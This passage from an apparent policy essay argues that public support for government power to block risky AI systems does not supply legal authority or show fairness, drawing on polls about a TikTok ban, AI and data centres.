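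### Public support and legal authority

Public acceptance does not determine whether an intervention is lawful. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law weeks before Pew found that just a third of adults supported a ban. Four in five Americans would let the federal government block a risky AI system, but Congress has not granted it a general power to do so. Public support also doesn't show that a particular order would be fair. People who want the government to have the final say may still think a company deserves a written explanation and more than 90 minutes' notice.

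Voters can press Congress to supply the missing authority. An NBC exit poll in November 2026, which Lau and colleagues cite, found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This is evidence that the subject mattered to voters, but it doesn't show that they wanted safety review, either before or after release. The question also combined AI with data centres, which are unpopular for separate reasons. The share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49 per cent in early 2026 to 61 per cent that summer, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.
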